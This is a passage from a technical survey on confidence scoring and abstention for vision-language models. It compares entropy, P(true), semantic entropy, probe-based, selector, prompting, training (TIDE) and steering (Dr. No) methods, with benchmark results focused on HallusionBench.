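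Dividing the logits can't reorder yes/no answers, so some of the loss probably comes from top-p truncation, which the team applied before measuring entropy. Truncation keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their probabilities total at least 90%. If one token already has 90%, it is the only one kept and the entropy is exactly zero. In a two-way choice at *T* = 0.1, this happens whenever the more likely word's original probability is above about 55%, so most answers tie at zero. At *T* = 1, that probability must be at least 90%.

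For one-word answers from an open model, an evaluator can skip the second pass and read the logits of "yes" and "no" before temperature and truncation change them. Longer answers need the second pass because a different early word changes the probabilities of all the words after it.

### Asking the model about its own answer

An evaluator can ask any model to give a confidence score from 0 to 100 with its answer. This takes almost no extra computation, but it was one of the weakest methods that Seifi and colleagues tested, with an average AUROC of 0.60. About 10% of replies did not follow the requested format, and 80.7% of the rest gave a score of 100 whether the answer was right or wrong. About 73% of all answers therefore had the same top score. A threshold can't separate tied answers, so the system has to give all of them or none.

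P(true) gets a finer score from a similar question. The evaluator shows the model the image, the question and its own answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) true or (B) false. The score is

P(true) = *p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

This score's average AUROC was 0.71, rising with model size from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 to 72 billion. No other score in the study improved so clearly with size. But it did poorly on MM-Vet, a benchmark with short free-form answers, with an AUROC of 0.63. Seifi and colleagues suggest that the model has little to evaluate when an answer is a single word.

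P(true) also has a weakness on edited images. The same model scores the answer using the same picture, so if it first gave the textbook answer from memory, it may well rate that answer as true.

### Agreement across rephrased questions

Khan and Fu (2024), in *Consistency and Uncertainty*, showed that plain confidence can fail badly on difficult questions. They tested BLIP, a small vision-language model. On VQA v2, which resembled its training data, BLIP was almost always right once it withheld its least confident 40% of answers. On AdVQA, whose questions people wrote to fool models, and on OK-VQA, which requires outside knowledge, BLIP withheld half its answers and still had an error rate of about 40% on the rest. Many of its wrong answers on AdVQA had high confidence.

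Khan and Fu proposed a score that requires only the model's text output:

1. Ask the model the question and record its answer.
2. Give the image and that answer to a small question-writing model, which writes a question that the answer would fit.
3. Ask the original model the new question.
4. Repeat this *k* times. The score is the share of new answers that match the original.

With up to five rephrasings of each question, answers with higher agreement were more accurate on all three datasets, though the relationship was weakest on AdVQA. Agreement also ranked answers differently than the model's confidence did, so it helped identify some errors made with high confidence. Agreement was useful even though many of the generated questions differed in meaning from the original.

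On HallusionBench, the question-writing model in the second step would need to see the original question, not just the image and the answer. An answer such as "three cups" limits what the question could have been, but "yes" fits countless questions about any picture. Even with this change, a model that has learned the textbook answer to an illusion can repeat it for every rewording and get a perfect agreement score for a wrong answer.

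### Semantic entropy on short answers

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. Suppose an evaluator asks ten times how many cups are on a table, at a temperature of 1. "Three" and "There are three cups" mean the same, while "four" does not. A language model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of cluster *k*, then

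semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

The evaluator can compute the shares by counting the answers or by weighting them by their probabilities. With ten samples, the vision-language model runs eleven times for each question, and the comparisons can take 90 calls to the language model.

Semantic entropy adds little on yes/no questions because the answers can form at most two clusters, and "yes" and "no" are distinct without any comparison of meanings. If each cluster's share is found by counting samples, ten samples allow only six possible scores, from a 10–0 split to a 5–5 split. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 95% will answer "yes" all ten times in 60% of cases, and one that gives it 99% will do so in 90% of cases, so the two answers will usually get the same score despite their different probabilities. If an open model answers directly, the evaluator can read the probability itself,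 which is more precise and takes less computation than estimating it with semantic entropy.

Sampling makes more sense for a closed model that returns only text. It can also help when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The reasoning may make "yes" almost certain by the time the model writes it, but another sample might contain different reasoning and end with "no".

Seifi and colleagues found that ten samples formed an average of 1.4 clusters on ScienceQA and 2.3 on MMMU, both multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 5.6 on the short free-form answers of MM-Vet. On ScienceQA, semantic entropy still had the same AUROC as maximum token entropy at *T* = 1 (0.79), but it needed eleven model calls instead of two. On MMMU, its AUROC was lower (0.68 against 0.72).

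Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that also counts partial overlap in meaning, such as when one answer implies another but not the reverse. On MM-Vet, it raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.81. On multiple-choice questions, it gave the same results as semantic entropy, and it would do the same on yes/no questions.

Other variants change the image. VL-Uncertainty blurs it by increasing amounts and rewords the question before clustering the answers, while VASE compares clusters from the original image with clusters from a noisy one. Seifi and colleagues found neither consistently better than plain sampling in their tests. *Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to audio, video and 3D data. Its AUROC for GPT-4o on MM-Vet was 0.56, still close to chance, compared with 0.53 for semantic entropy.

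Blurring could make confidence scores misleading on HallusionBench, because some of its edits change only a few characters and blur can hide them. A model that had read the edited characters correctly might go back to the familiar answer, making its right answer look unstable, while a model that had ignored the edit would repeat its wrong answer every time and look certain. Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur moves decisions towards the expected answer, which supports this concern.

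### The best score depends on the length of the answer

The next table gives Seifi and colleagues' main results, averaged over twelve models. Each cell shows AUROC, then coverage at 20% risk. They used five benchmarks, not including HallusionBench, and asked the MM-Vet questions twice, once for short answers and once for long ones.

| Score | Model calls | Short answers | One sentence | Several sentences |
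|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 / 33% | 0.62 / 39% | 0.61 / 14% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 / 45% | 0.72 / 65% | 0.72 / 36% |
| Maximum entropy, *T* = 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 / 32% | 0.60 / 19% | 0.56 / 8% |
| Maximum entropy, *T* = 1 | 2 | 0.75 / 49% | 0.64 / 47% | 0.57 / 9% |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 / 47% | 0.64 / 44% | 0.72 / 30% |
| VL-Uncertainty | 11 | 0.72 / 48% | 0.61 / 40% | 0.73 / 31% |
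| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 / 51% | 0.68 / 56% | 0.74 / 33% |

Token entropy is nearly the best score for short answers but close to useless for long ones, because whether a long answer is right depends little on any single word. P(true) is best for single-sentence answers. For long answers, kernel language entropy has the best AUROC, but P(true) has better coverage and takes much less compute.

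The best average coverage on short answers was about 50%, even when users accept one error in every five answers. Confidence scores that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would allow 78%, because the models were right 62% of the time and 0.62/0.8 is 0.78. Coverage also varied widely between benchmarks. Most scores allowed at least 90% coverage on ScienceQA, where average accuracy was 84.9%, but none allowed more than 20% on MMMU, where average accuracy was 45.8%. The choice of model affected coverage more than the choice of score did, mainly because some models were more accurate.

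Seifi and colleagues then combined the scores that take little compute, using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. They also ran a separate prompt that let the model reply "unknown", and ranked answers as least reliable when it did. On short answers, AUROC rose to 0.81, but coverage at 20% risk stayed at 49%. The "unknown" replies evidently caught errors that already ranked fairly low in confidence, but not the confident errors that limit coverage.

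These results favour starting with the plain yes/no probability for HallusionBench. This is an extrapolation, because none of the five benchmarks consists mainly of images people edited to contradict prior knowledge.

### Testing whether the answer depends on the image

Ordinary confidence scores do worst on edited images. In *VAUQ*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) used ViLP, a dataset that asks the same question about an ordinary image and one that contradicts common knowledge. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, token entropy performed 40.9% worse as a confidence score on the contradictory images. Stated confidence and semantic entropy also did substantially worse.

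VAUQ measures how much a model's certainty depends on the image. It runs the model once and uses its attention weights to find the parts of the image that most influenced the answer. It then hides those parts and runs the model again. If *H* is the original entropy and *H*ₘ the entropy after masking, the score is

*s* = *H* − α(*H*ₘ − *H*)

A higher *s* means the answer is more likely to be wrong, and α sets the weight of the image test. Suppose two answers both have an entropy of 0.20, and masking raises the first to 0.60 but the second only to 0.25. With α = 1, their scores are −0.20 and 0.15, so the second answer, which barely depended on the image, is rated less reliable.

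On ViLP, VAUQ reached an AUROC of 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 0.64 for the best rival method. The gain was much smaller for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (0.64 against 0.61), and VL-Uncertainty beat VAUQ for InternVL3.5-8B (0.67 against 0.65). The large gain may therefore be specific to LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model that made little use of images. Park and colleagues' main tests cover ViLP and three other benchmarks, but not HallusionBench.

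The formula can also miss the image's effect on yes/no questions. Suppose a model correctly reads the edited map on which New Mexico is larger than Texas, and says "yes" with 95% probability. With the states hidden, it relies on memory and says "no" with 95% probability. The entropy is 0.20 both times, so VAUQ measures no effect from the image, even though the image reversed the answer. An evaluator could avoid this by comparing the probability of the original answer instead, which falls from 95% to 5%.

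Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual hallucination detection in large vision-language models via evidential conflict*, look for conflicting evidence in the features of a model's last layer. The method takes only one run of the model but requires access to its internals. It improved average AUROC by 4 to 10% over conventional scores, depending on the model, and reached 0.71 to 0.73 on questions about scenes.

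### HalluPrism's tests on HallusionBench

Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *HalluPrism*, tested confidence scores directly on HallusionBench's 951 image questions, as well as on POPE, VizWiz and VSR, a set of statements about where objects are. They ran four open models on 14,610 examples each, which makes 58,440 answers. For each answer, they recorded the model's confidence *c*, which for a one-word answer is essentially that word's probability. They then changed the input in three ways to see how the answer responded:

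- Degraded image (*V*): they blurred the image, cropped it, darkened it and added noise, one at a time. *V* is 0.6 × the share of these versions that changed the answer + 0.4 × twice the average change in confidence, with the doubled change capped at 1.
- Blank image (*L*): they replaced the image with a blank one. *L* is the new confidence divided by *c*, with a maximum of 1.
- Grounding check (*A*): they asked the model to describe the image in one sentence before answering. *A* is 0.5 if the answer changed, plus the change in confidence up to 0.5.

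Suppose a model says "yes" with a confidence of 0.90. One of the four degraded images changes the answer, and confidence changes by 0.10 on average, so *V* is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.23. On a blank image, confidence is 0.81, so *L* is 0.90. After describing the image, the model says "no" with a confidence of 0.70, so *A* is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.70. The procedure takes seven model calls, or eight on VSR, where an extra check reverses the spatial relation.

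*L* has the same weakness as VAUQ, because it stays high if the model confidently gives the opposite answer on a blank image. Prakash and colleagues also tested a stricter version that counts only when the answer stays the same.

#### Predicting the type of failure

The team first used these scores to predict a "failure family", which on HallusionBench was either "attribute" or "object". A classifier that used only confidence had an AUROC of 0.634. The AUROC was 0.769 with *V*, *L* and *A* instead, and 0.801 with all four.

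This is weaker evidence about errors than it seems, because every question has a family label, even those the model answered correctly. The counts of 360 attribute and 591 object questions exactly match the numbers of visual-supplement and visual-dependent questions with images. The classifier therefore seems to have learned to distinguish charts and maps from illusions and similar items, rather than to identify why a particular answer was wrong.

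The larger gain across all four benchmarks, from 0.78 to 0.95, has a similar problem. The failure families follow the benchmarks so closely that knowing only a question's benchmark gives an AUROC of 0.976.

The appendix also splits HallusionBench into groups of 447 and 504 questions per model, labelled "visual-required" and "not visual-required". These group sizes match the numbers of questions with original and edited images. If the groups are split this way, the four models averaged 65.8% accuracy on original images and 56.3% on edited ones, but the average *V*, *L* and *A* differed by no more than 0.01 between the groups. The probe scores would then barely reflect the greater difficulty of the edited images.

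#### Using the probes to decide when to abstain

Prakash and colleagues combined the probes with confidence in three ways:

- maximum penalty: *c* × (1 − the largest of *V*, *L* and *A*)
- weighted: *c* × (1 − 0.3*V* − 0.3*L* − 0.4*A*)
- geometric: *c* × ((1 − *V*)(1 − *L*)(1 − *A*))^(1/3)

The answer in the example would score 0.09, 0.34 and 0.26. The next table compares plain confidence on HallusionBench with each model's best combination.

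| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: confidence / best combination | Risk at 60% coverage: confidence / best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 74.4% | 0.675 / 0.610 | 18.1% / 20.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 68.2% | 0.690 / 0.605 | 22.5% / 26.7% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 52.6% | 0.609 / 0.552 | 41.8% / 45.1% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna | 47.7% | 0.578 / 0.552 | 49.3% / 51.1% |

Plain confidence beat the best of the three combinations for all four models, using a seventh of the compute. The comparison favoured the combinations, because the best one was chosen after seeing the results.

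But plain confidence did not work well either. With Qwen3-VL, withholding 40% of the answers lowered risk from 25.6% to 18.1%, but about 63% of the withheld answers were right. The confidence score's AUROC was 0.675 on HallusionBench and 0.826 on POPE, so a score that works well on questions about whether objects are present may be much less useful on illusions and edited charts.

Across all four benchmarks, Qwen3-VL's AUROC fell from 0.81 with confidence to 0.73 with the best combination. The methods differed much more at low coverage. When the system answered only the top 5% of questions from all models and benchmarks, risk was 1.8% with confidence, 2.3% with the weighted score, 22.5% with the geometric score and 29.0% with the maximum penalty. POPE supplies 62% of those answers, so these figures are weak evidence about HallusionBench on its own.

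The maximum penalty did so badly because it almost always reduced to *c* × (1 − *L*), the fall in confidence when the image disappears. This happens when *L* is the largest of the three probe scores, as it was for 99.7% of answers. An answer whose confidence falls from 99% to 98% scores 0.01, and one whose confidence falls from 60% to 50% scores 0.10. The system would therefore answer the question at 60% confidence before the one at 99%.

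#### Why the type of error may not help

A test that perfectly separates two types of error can still be useless for deciding when to abstain. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with the same confidence, and 80 are right. Of the 20 errors, 10 are misreadings that change when the image is blurred, and 10 come from memory and stay the same, so blurring separates the two types perfectly. But if 40 of the right answers also change and 40 do not, each group contains 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and the risk is 20% whichever group the system answers.

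Differences among the wrong answers need not help separate them from the right ones. Prakash and colleagues prove that such cases exist. They also show when a penalty changes the order of two answers. If answer *i* has higher confidence than answer *j*, and the formula multiplies their confidences by *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ, then *j* moves ahead when

*m*ⱼ / *m*ᵢ > *c*ᵢ / *c*ⱼ

For example, a right answer with a confidence of 0.95 and a multiplier of 0.5 scores 0.475, so it now ranks below a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.60 and a multiplier of 0.9, which scores 0.54. The multiplier harms the ranking if right answers are as sensitive to the probes as wrong ones, which is quite possible when reading the image correctly depends on a small detail.

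These results don't rule out image tests as part of a confidence score. Prakash and colleagues tried only three formulas with fixed weights and left open whether a trained combination would do better. VAUQ improved ranking on several benchmarks, perhaps because it keeps the original entropy as a large part of the score and lets the evaluator adjust α. With α at zero, VAUQ is just entropy, so an evaluator can check on separate questions whether the image test helps.

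The paper also warns against treating *V*, *L* and *A* as causes. It reports 48 tests of stronger changes, each meant to affect mainly one score, and the intended score changed most in only 18. Replacing HallusionBench's questions with an unrelated one was meant to affect mainly *L*, but for Qwen3-VL, *A* changed twice as much as *L*. Human judgments were not much clearer, with all three annotators choosing the same cause for only 20.5% of 200 examples.

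#### Using the probes to choose a correction

HalluPrism can also use the probes to choose how to ask the question again. It compares each score with its usual range for that model and benchmark, and picks the score that stands out most. For *V*, it enlarges and sharpens the image. For *L*, it tells the model to ignore common sense and rely on the image. For *A*, it tells the model to describe the image before answering.

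The comparison was a generic prompt that told the model to think step by step on every question. On HallusionBench, the results were:

| Model | Wrong answers fixed: matched / generic | Right answers broken: matched / generic | Accuracy: matched / generic / no correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 16.5% / 8.6% | 5.8% / 6.6% | 74.3% / 71.7% / 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 | 12.6% / 9.3% | 4.9% / 15.1% | 68.9% / 60.9% / 68.2% |
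| LLaVA-Mistral | 12.0% / 8.2% | 8.4% / 10.6% | 53.8% / 50.9% / 52.6% |
| LLaVA-Vicuna | 13.3% / 6.4% | 9.0% / 6.6% | 50.4% / 47.9% / 47.7% |

The matched corrections beat the generic prompt for every model, but usually did little better than leaving the answers alone. For Qwen3-VL, for example, they fixed 16.5% of the wrong answers and broke only 5.8% of the right ones, but there were almost three times as many right answers, so the effects cancelled out. Across all four benchmarks, accuracy was highest without any correction, at 76.6%, compared with 75.9% for matched corrections and 75.7% for the generic prompt. Correcting only the answers that are likely to be wrong would help more, but that again requires a good confidence score.

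### Selectors that check the visual evidence

Whitehead and colleagues' selector used the answering model's internal features, which companies generally do not provide for their best models. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) built a selector that needs only the model's outputs.

The answering model must be able to zoom in on the image. It returns its reasoning, its answer and the crops it looked at. The selector, which is based on the small open model Gemma-3-4B, reads all of this and estimates three things:

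- correctness: whether the answer is right
- localization: whether the crops show the relevant part of the image
- coherence: whether the answer agrees with the crops

The final confidence score is 0.6 × correctness + 0.3 × localization + 0.1 × coherence. For training, localization counted as successful if the crops covered an average of at least 75% of the marked areas. The coherence labels came from another vision-language model, and people agreed with them on 92% of 200 examples.

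Rodriguez and Rohrbach trained the selector only on answers from Pixel-Reasoner, an open model, to questions about photographs and financial documents. They then used it unchanged on five other benchmarks and on two closed models, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the coverage of a selector trained only on correctness with that of SIEVES. Both selectors received the same crops and cost the same to run.

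| Benchmark | Risk limit | Pixel-Reasoner | o3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (small details in photographs) | 5% | 1.4% / 9.7% | 0.0% / 23.1% | 40.7% / 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large images) | 1% | 0.0% / 2.3% | 1.0% / 8.0% | 4.5% / 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables and aerial images) | 5% | 0.0% / 4.0% | 0.1% / 1.7% | 1.2% / 12.2% |
| AdVQA | 10% | 0.2% / 2.8% | 3.8% / 8.2% | 32.5% / 33.3% |
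| VizWiz | 20% | 0.1% / 7.6% | 0.0% / 11.7% | 0.0% / 8.1% |

SIEVES had higher coverage in all 15 comparisons, so what it learned about evidence seems to transfer to other models. But coverage is usually still low. On VizWiz, SIEVES with o3 answered fewer than one question in eight, even though the limit allowed one error in five answers. The 95.0% coverage for Gemini on V* Bench is less impressive than it looks, because Gemini was right 94.3% of the time and asking another model whether each answer was correct gave 93.5% coverage.

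The risk limits in the table also tend to produce large differences. For each benchmark, Rodriguez and Rohrbach chose the lowest limit at which at least one method reached 10% coverage. Over the whole risk-coverage curve, the gains were smaller. For o3 on AdVQA, AURC (multiplied by 100) fell only from 20.1 to 19.6, and on HR-Bench-8k the simpler selector had the better AURC for two of the three models.

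Most of the benefit seems to come from localization. With Pixel-Reasoner, average coverage over the five benchmarks and seven risk limits was 24.1% for a selector trained only on correctness and 27.0% after adding localization. Adding coherence as well left it at 27.0%.

SIEVES also costs less than repeated sampling. On average, answering 100 questions once cost $1.85, and the selector added less than one cent, while sampling five answers per question and measuring their agreement cost $9.83. On V* Bench at 5% risk, agreement reached 59.4% coverage and SIEVES reached 42.6%, but on HR-Bench-8k at 1% risk, agreement reached 0% and SIEVES reached 5.2%. Weighting the five answers by their SIEVES scores gave higher coverage than either method alone, with 69.2% on V* Bench and 17.8% on HR-Bench-8k at the same risk levels.

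Rodriguez and Rohrbach did not test SIEVES on HallusionBench. It might work well on the benchmark's charts and maps, where a crop can show the number or border that decides the answer. Illusions would be harder, because a model can zoom in on the right two lines and still misjudge their lengths. The selector would then have to compare the lines itself, and it could make the same mistake.

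## Prompting, training or steering a model to decline

Methods based on confidence scores use a rule outside the model to decide when to abstain. A model can also decline in its answer, for example by writing "I can't tell from this image". Developers can get a model to do this by prompting it, training it, or steering it, which means changing its internal activations while it processes the question.

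A model that declines in this way usually has a single operating point (one coverage and one risk) instead of a curve. Making it more cautious usually takes a new prompt or another round of training, and the effect on coverage is hard to predict.

### Recognising a refusal in free text

Before calculating coverage, the evaluator has to classify every reply as an answer or an abstention. The simplest method is to search for set phrases. In their multiple-choice tests, Hasanov and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it chose the abstention option or matched one of four phrases, such as "I cannot answer". A reply like "The picture is too dark to read" matches none of them, so it would count as a wrong answer.

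Language models can judge replies more flexibly, but their judgements depend on their instructions. *TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) had three models vote on each reply. A hedged reply that still commits to an answer counts as an answer, which is sensible. But "neither" counts as an abstention when the question offers two choices. If a seesaw tips left and a model replies that neither side tips, the reply is false but is credited as an abstention. All three judges agreed on at least 88.3% of replies in every category, but judges given the same flawed instruction will make the same mistakes.

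Ahmed and colleagues tested two judges on 420 human-labelled replies. One judge received only the reply, and the other also received a caption of the image. Both detected about 96% of the mirages (answers that treat a missing or unrelated image as evidence). But only 60% of the replies the caption judge flagged were mirages, and only 48% of those the text-only judge flagged, so both overestimate the mirage rate. The measured false abstention rate also depends on the judge. For the same untrained model on the same valid images, it was 1.6% with the caption judge and 8.8% with the text-only judge.

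A correct refusal can still include the wrong reason. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, tested a method that adds a fixed refusal phrase whenever a classifier flags a question as unanswerable. It chose correctly between answering and declining 81.3% of the time, but only 26.0% of its replies had correct content, meaning a right answer or a valid explanation of what was missing. A blind user who is told that a photograph is too dark, when the label is actually out of frame, may retake it with the same framing.

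### Asking the model to abstain

Models rarely decline to answer unless the prompt mentions declining. He and Chen built a test of 300 questions about unedited photographs, half of them unanswerable. They first asked the models each question plainly, then asked them to judge whether it was answerable.

| Models | Prompt | Answerable questions accepted | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
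| 8 open models | Question only | 100.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 open models | "Is this answerable?" | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| 3 closed models | Question only | 98.0% | 16.3% |
| 3 closed models | "Is this answerable?" | 68.4% | 94.9% |

Asking the closed models whether a question was answerable made them reject almost a third of the questions they should have answered. Their share of correct decisions still rose from 57% to 82% on this balanced test. If only 10% of questions were unanswerable, that share would instead fall from 90% to 71%.

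*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) found that leading models tended to abstain when the question was broken or a page was absent, but tried to answer when the evidence was present but degraded. An extreme abstention instruction raised one abstention score from 1% to 41%. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested abstention on spatial questions. No model exceeded 55% on both the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions and the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained.

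Small changes in wording can affect when a model declines. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and asked five small open models to identify an object. At a visibility of about two metres, four of the models did no better than guessing, yet they gave their chosen answers an average probability of 68 to 84%.

An option reading "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" worked much better than those probabilities. As the fog thickened, abstention reached its halfway point slightly before accuracy had fallen halfway to chance. When the option was a plain "I don't know", one model reached its halfway point later, when visibility was about two thirds of the level at which accuracy had fallen halfway.

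The same prompt can be harmful on one benchmark and useful on another. Hasanov and colleagues prompted LLaVA-1.6 to reply "unanswerable" if, for example, a key object was missing, and the model lost most of its correct answers on UNK-VQA. They also used the prompt on MM-UPD questions that pair an ordinary version with one whose correct option is missing. Accuracy on the ordinary versions fell only from 81.1% to 75.7%, and the share of pairs with both versions right rose from 24.6% to 37.7%.

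Ahmed and colleagues measured the cost of prompting for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which they tested on questions shown with their own image, a blank one and two wrong ones:

| Instruction | Mirages on blank or wrong images | False abstention on valid images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Abstain if the evidence is missing | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| First classify whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |

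An instruction to answer directly had the opposite effect, doubling the mirage rate to 89.9%. EvalScope's default HallusionBench prompt demands YES or NO, so a lack of refusals under that prompt is not good evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

### TIDE: training with blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train models. Training examples normally show each question with its own image, so nothing penalizes a model for answering when the image is blank. The model may also have little reason to look at the image. If *Q* is the question, *V* the image and *A* the answer, then ignoring the image raises the lowest possible training loss by

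*I*(*A*; *V* | *Q*) = *H*(*A* | *Q*) − *H*(*A* | *Q*, *V*)

*H* is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, so the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. Suppose a training set repeats the question "Is the banana yellow?", the answer is "yes" 95% of the time, and the image always shows which answer is correct. Ignoring the image then raises the loss by only 0.20 per question, compared with 0.69 if the answers were evenly split.

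Their method, TIDE, has two stages:

1. Train the projector, which converts the image encoder's output into input for the language model. For each question, TIDE scores the correct image and four wrong ones by how well they match the question, and rewards a higher score for the correct one. This stage does not use the answers.
2. Freeze the projector and train small additions to the language model, called adapters. Each question appears with the same four kinds of image as in the test. The target is the normal answer for the valid image, a statement that the image is blank for the blank one, and a statement that the image does not show what the question asks about for the two wrong ones (one from the same domain and one from another).

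The second stage used 12,000 examples from 3,000 questions and gave the four kinds of image equal weight. Ahmed and colleagues tested TIDE on 1,000 other questions from the same ten domains. They trained ten base models, some with more than one random seed, for 15 configurations in total. The mirage rate on blank and wrong images fell in every configuration. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after.

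The improvement depended heavily on the type of image. The next table averages four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

| Input | What is measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | Mirages | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, other domain | Mirages | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same domain | Mirages | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Valid image | False abstentions | 2.6% | 14.8% |

Wrong images from the same domain, the most likely mix-up in practice, still produced mirages about a quarter of the time. The main drawback was false abstention, which ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four runs, which differed only in random seed. The lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, came from a run of another model, InternVL3-8B, that declined 44.3% of valid images and whose accuracy on them fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A mirage rate is therefore hard to judge without the false abstention rate from the same run.

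Developers can adjust this balance after training if they can change the model's logits. In one run, Ahmed and colleagues changed the logit of a refusal's first token by a fixed amount. On their development questions, false abstention fell from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. Much of the difference between seeds may therefore reflect how readily the models decline rather than how well they recognise a wrong image.

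The second stage seems to account for most of the reduction in mirages. Used alone, it gave a mirage rate of 6.1% on the development questions, about the same as both stages together. Training the projector alone increased Qwen's mirage rate.

The model also had to see each kind of invalid image during training. When Ahmed and colleagues trained it with only valid and blank images, mirages on blank images disappeared, but the model still gave mirages for 91.6% of wrong images. Training it to decline unanswerable questions about valid images was evidently not enough either, as the overall mirage rate was still 77.3%.

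TIDE transferred to MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark whose questions can't be answered without their images. Ahmed and colleagues built blank and wrong-image versions of 1,028 questions and tested one trained Qwen model on them without further training. The mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on valid images went from 56.3% to 56.7% and false abstention rose from 0.7% to 2.7%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the style of the original test, although it comes from a single seed.

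### Why TIDE did not help on HallusionBench

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and four trained configurations on all 1,129 HallusionBench questions. The official GPT-4 grading gave these results:

| Configuration | aAcc | fAcc | qAcc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.2% | 34.4% | 20.2% |
| TIDE | 56.7% | 30.6% | 22.6% |
| Second stage only | 57.0% | 32.9% | 24.0% |
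| Stages in reverse order | 50.6% | 25.4% | 18.9% |
| First stage plus a rule that rejects poorly matched images | 48.2% | 26.6% | 15.6% |

None of the trained configurations beat the original model by more than sampling error. TIDE declined 118 questions, but 80 of these had no image, and the official rules count declining those as correct. It declined only 38 of the 951 questions that had an image, or 4.0%.

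A second grading used fixed text rules instead of GPT-4. Under these rules, every configuration declined fewer than 9% of the image questions, so abstention explains little of the drop in scores. The answers themselves got worse, with clear yes-or-no answers to image questions right 71.4% of the time for the original model and 65.5% for TIDE. The models trained with the second stage answered "yes" to between 55% and 67% of image questions, although only 43% of the reference answers are "yes". TIDE's losses were concentrated on edited images.

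The official GPT-4 grading does not confirm that TIDE lowered overall accuracy, but neither it nor the text-rule grading shows an improvement. The two gradings differ partly because GPT-4 was stricter with the original model's long answers. The original model's qAcc was 20.2% under GPT-4 and 37.4% under the text rules for the same replies.

This result makes sense because TIDE trains a model to check whether it has the right image for the question, and HallusionBench's image questions always come with the right image. The edited map that swaps New Mexico and Texas shows both states, so a model that performed this check perfectly would still answer. To answer correctly, it must also rely on the map rather than its memory. Similarly, an illusion shows the two lines that the question is about, and the difficulty is comparing them. TIDE's training contains no examples designed to teach either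 skill, and it never rewards a model for declining on the grounds that it might misread a valid image.

Other training methods can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of missing evidence. He and Chen's method, Rep2Act, trains a model to write a letter marking the question as answerable or unanswerable before it replies, and to keep the reply consistent with that letter. On new questions from their own benchmark, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's rate of correct decisions about whether to answer from 56.7% to 86.3%. On UNK-VQA, the rate rose only from 50.6% to 55.4%.

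### Dr. No: steering internal features

Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged. Dr. No, the method of Hasanov and colleagues, relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the model's internal activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For LLaVA-1.6, each autoencoder has 32,768 features. Dr. No looks for the ones linked to declining and answering:

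1. Build 25,000 multiple-choice questions from GQA, a set of questions about photographs, and give each an "Unanswerable" option. 5,000 are answerable. The other 20,000 have a mismatched image, ask about an absent object, contain a false premise or lack the correct option.
2. Run the model and keep only its correct decisions, which are the unanswerable questions it declined and the answerable ones it got right.
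3. Compare each feature's average activation in the two groups. Select the three features most strongly linked to declining and the three most strongly linked to answering.
4. When a new question comes in, strengthen the first three and weaken the others while the model processes the prompt.

If *h* is the model's internal activation at the chosen layer, Dr. No replaces it with

*h* + *g* × α × (*v*ₐ − *v*ₖ)

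Here *v*ₐ is the sum of the directions for the declining features, *v*ₖ is the sum for the answering features, and α sets the strength. The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises when the declining features are already active. With the paper's settings, *g* is 0.88 for an activation typical of the declined examples and 0.12 for one typical of the answered examples. Steering therefore mostly strengthens a tendency the model already shows, which should limit false abstention.

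The next table compares Dr. No with thresholds on three confidence scores and with a simpler method that adds a fixed amount to the logit of the abstention option. The harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), is low if either accuracy is low, so a model that declines every question scores zero. The MM-UPD columns show the share of pairs for which the model gets both the ordinary and the unsolvable version right.

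| Method | UNK-VQA: answerable / unanswerable | UNK-VQA: harmonic mean | MM-UPD: correct option missing | MM-UPD: unrelated options | MM-UPD: wrong image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.5 / 33.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 53.4 |
| Threshold on P(true) | 30.4 / 48.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Threshold on log-probability | 31.1 / 44.8 | 36.7 | 41.3 | 48.4 | 54.7 |
| Threshold on entropy | 29.0 / 49.8 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
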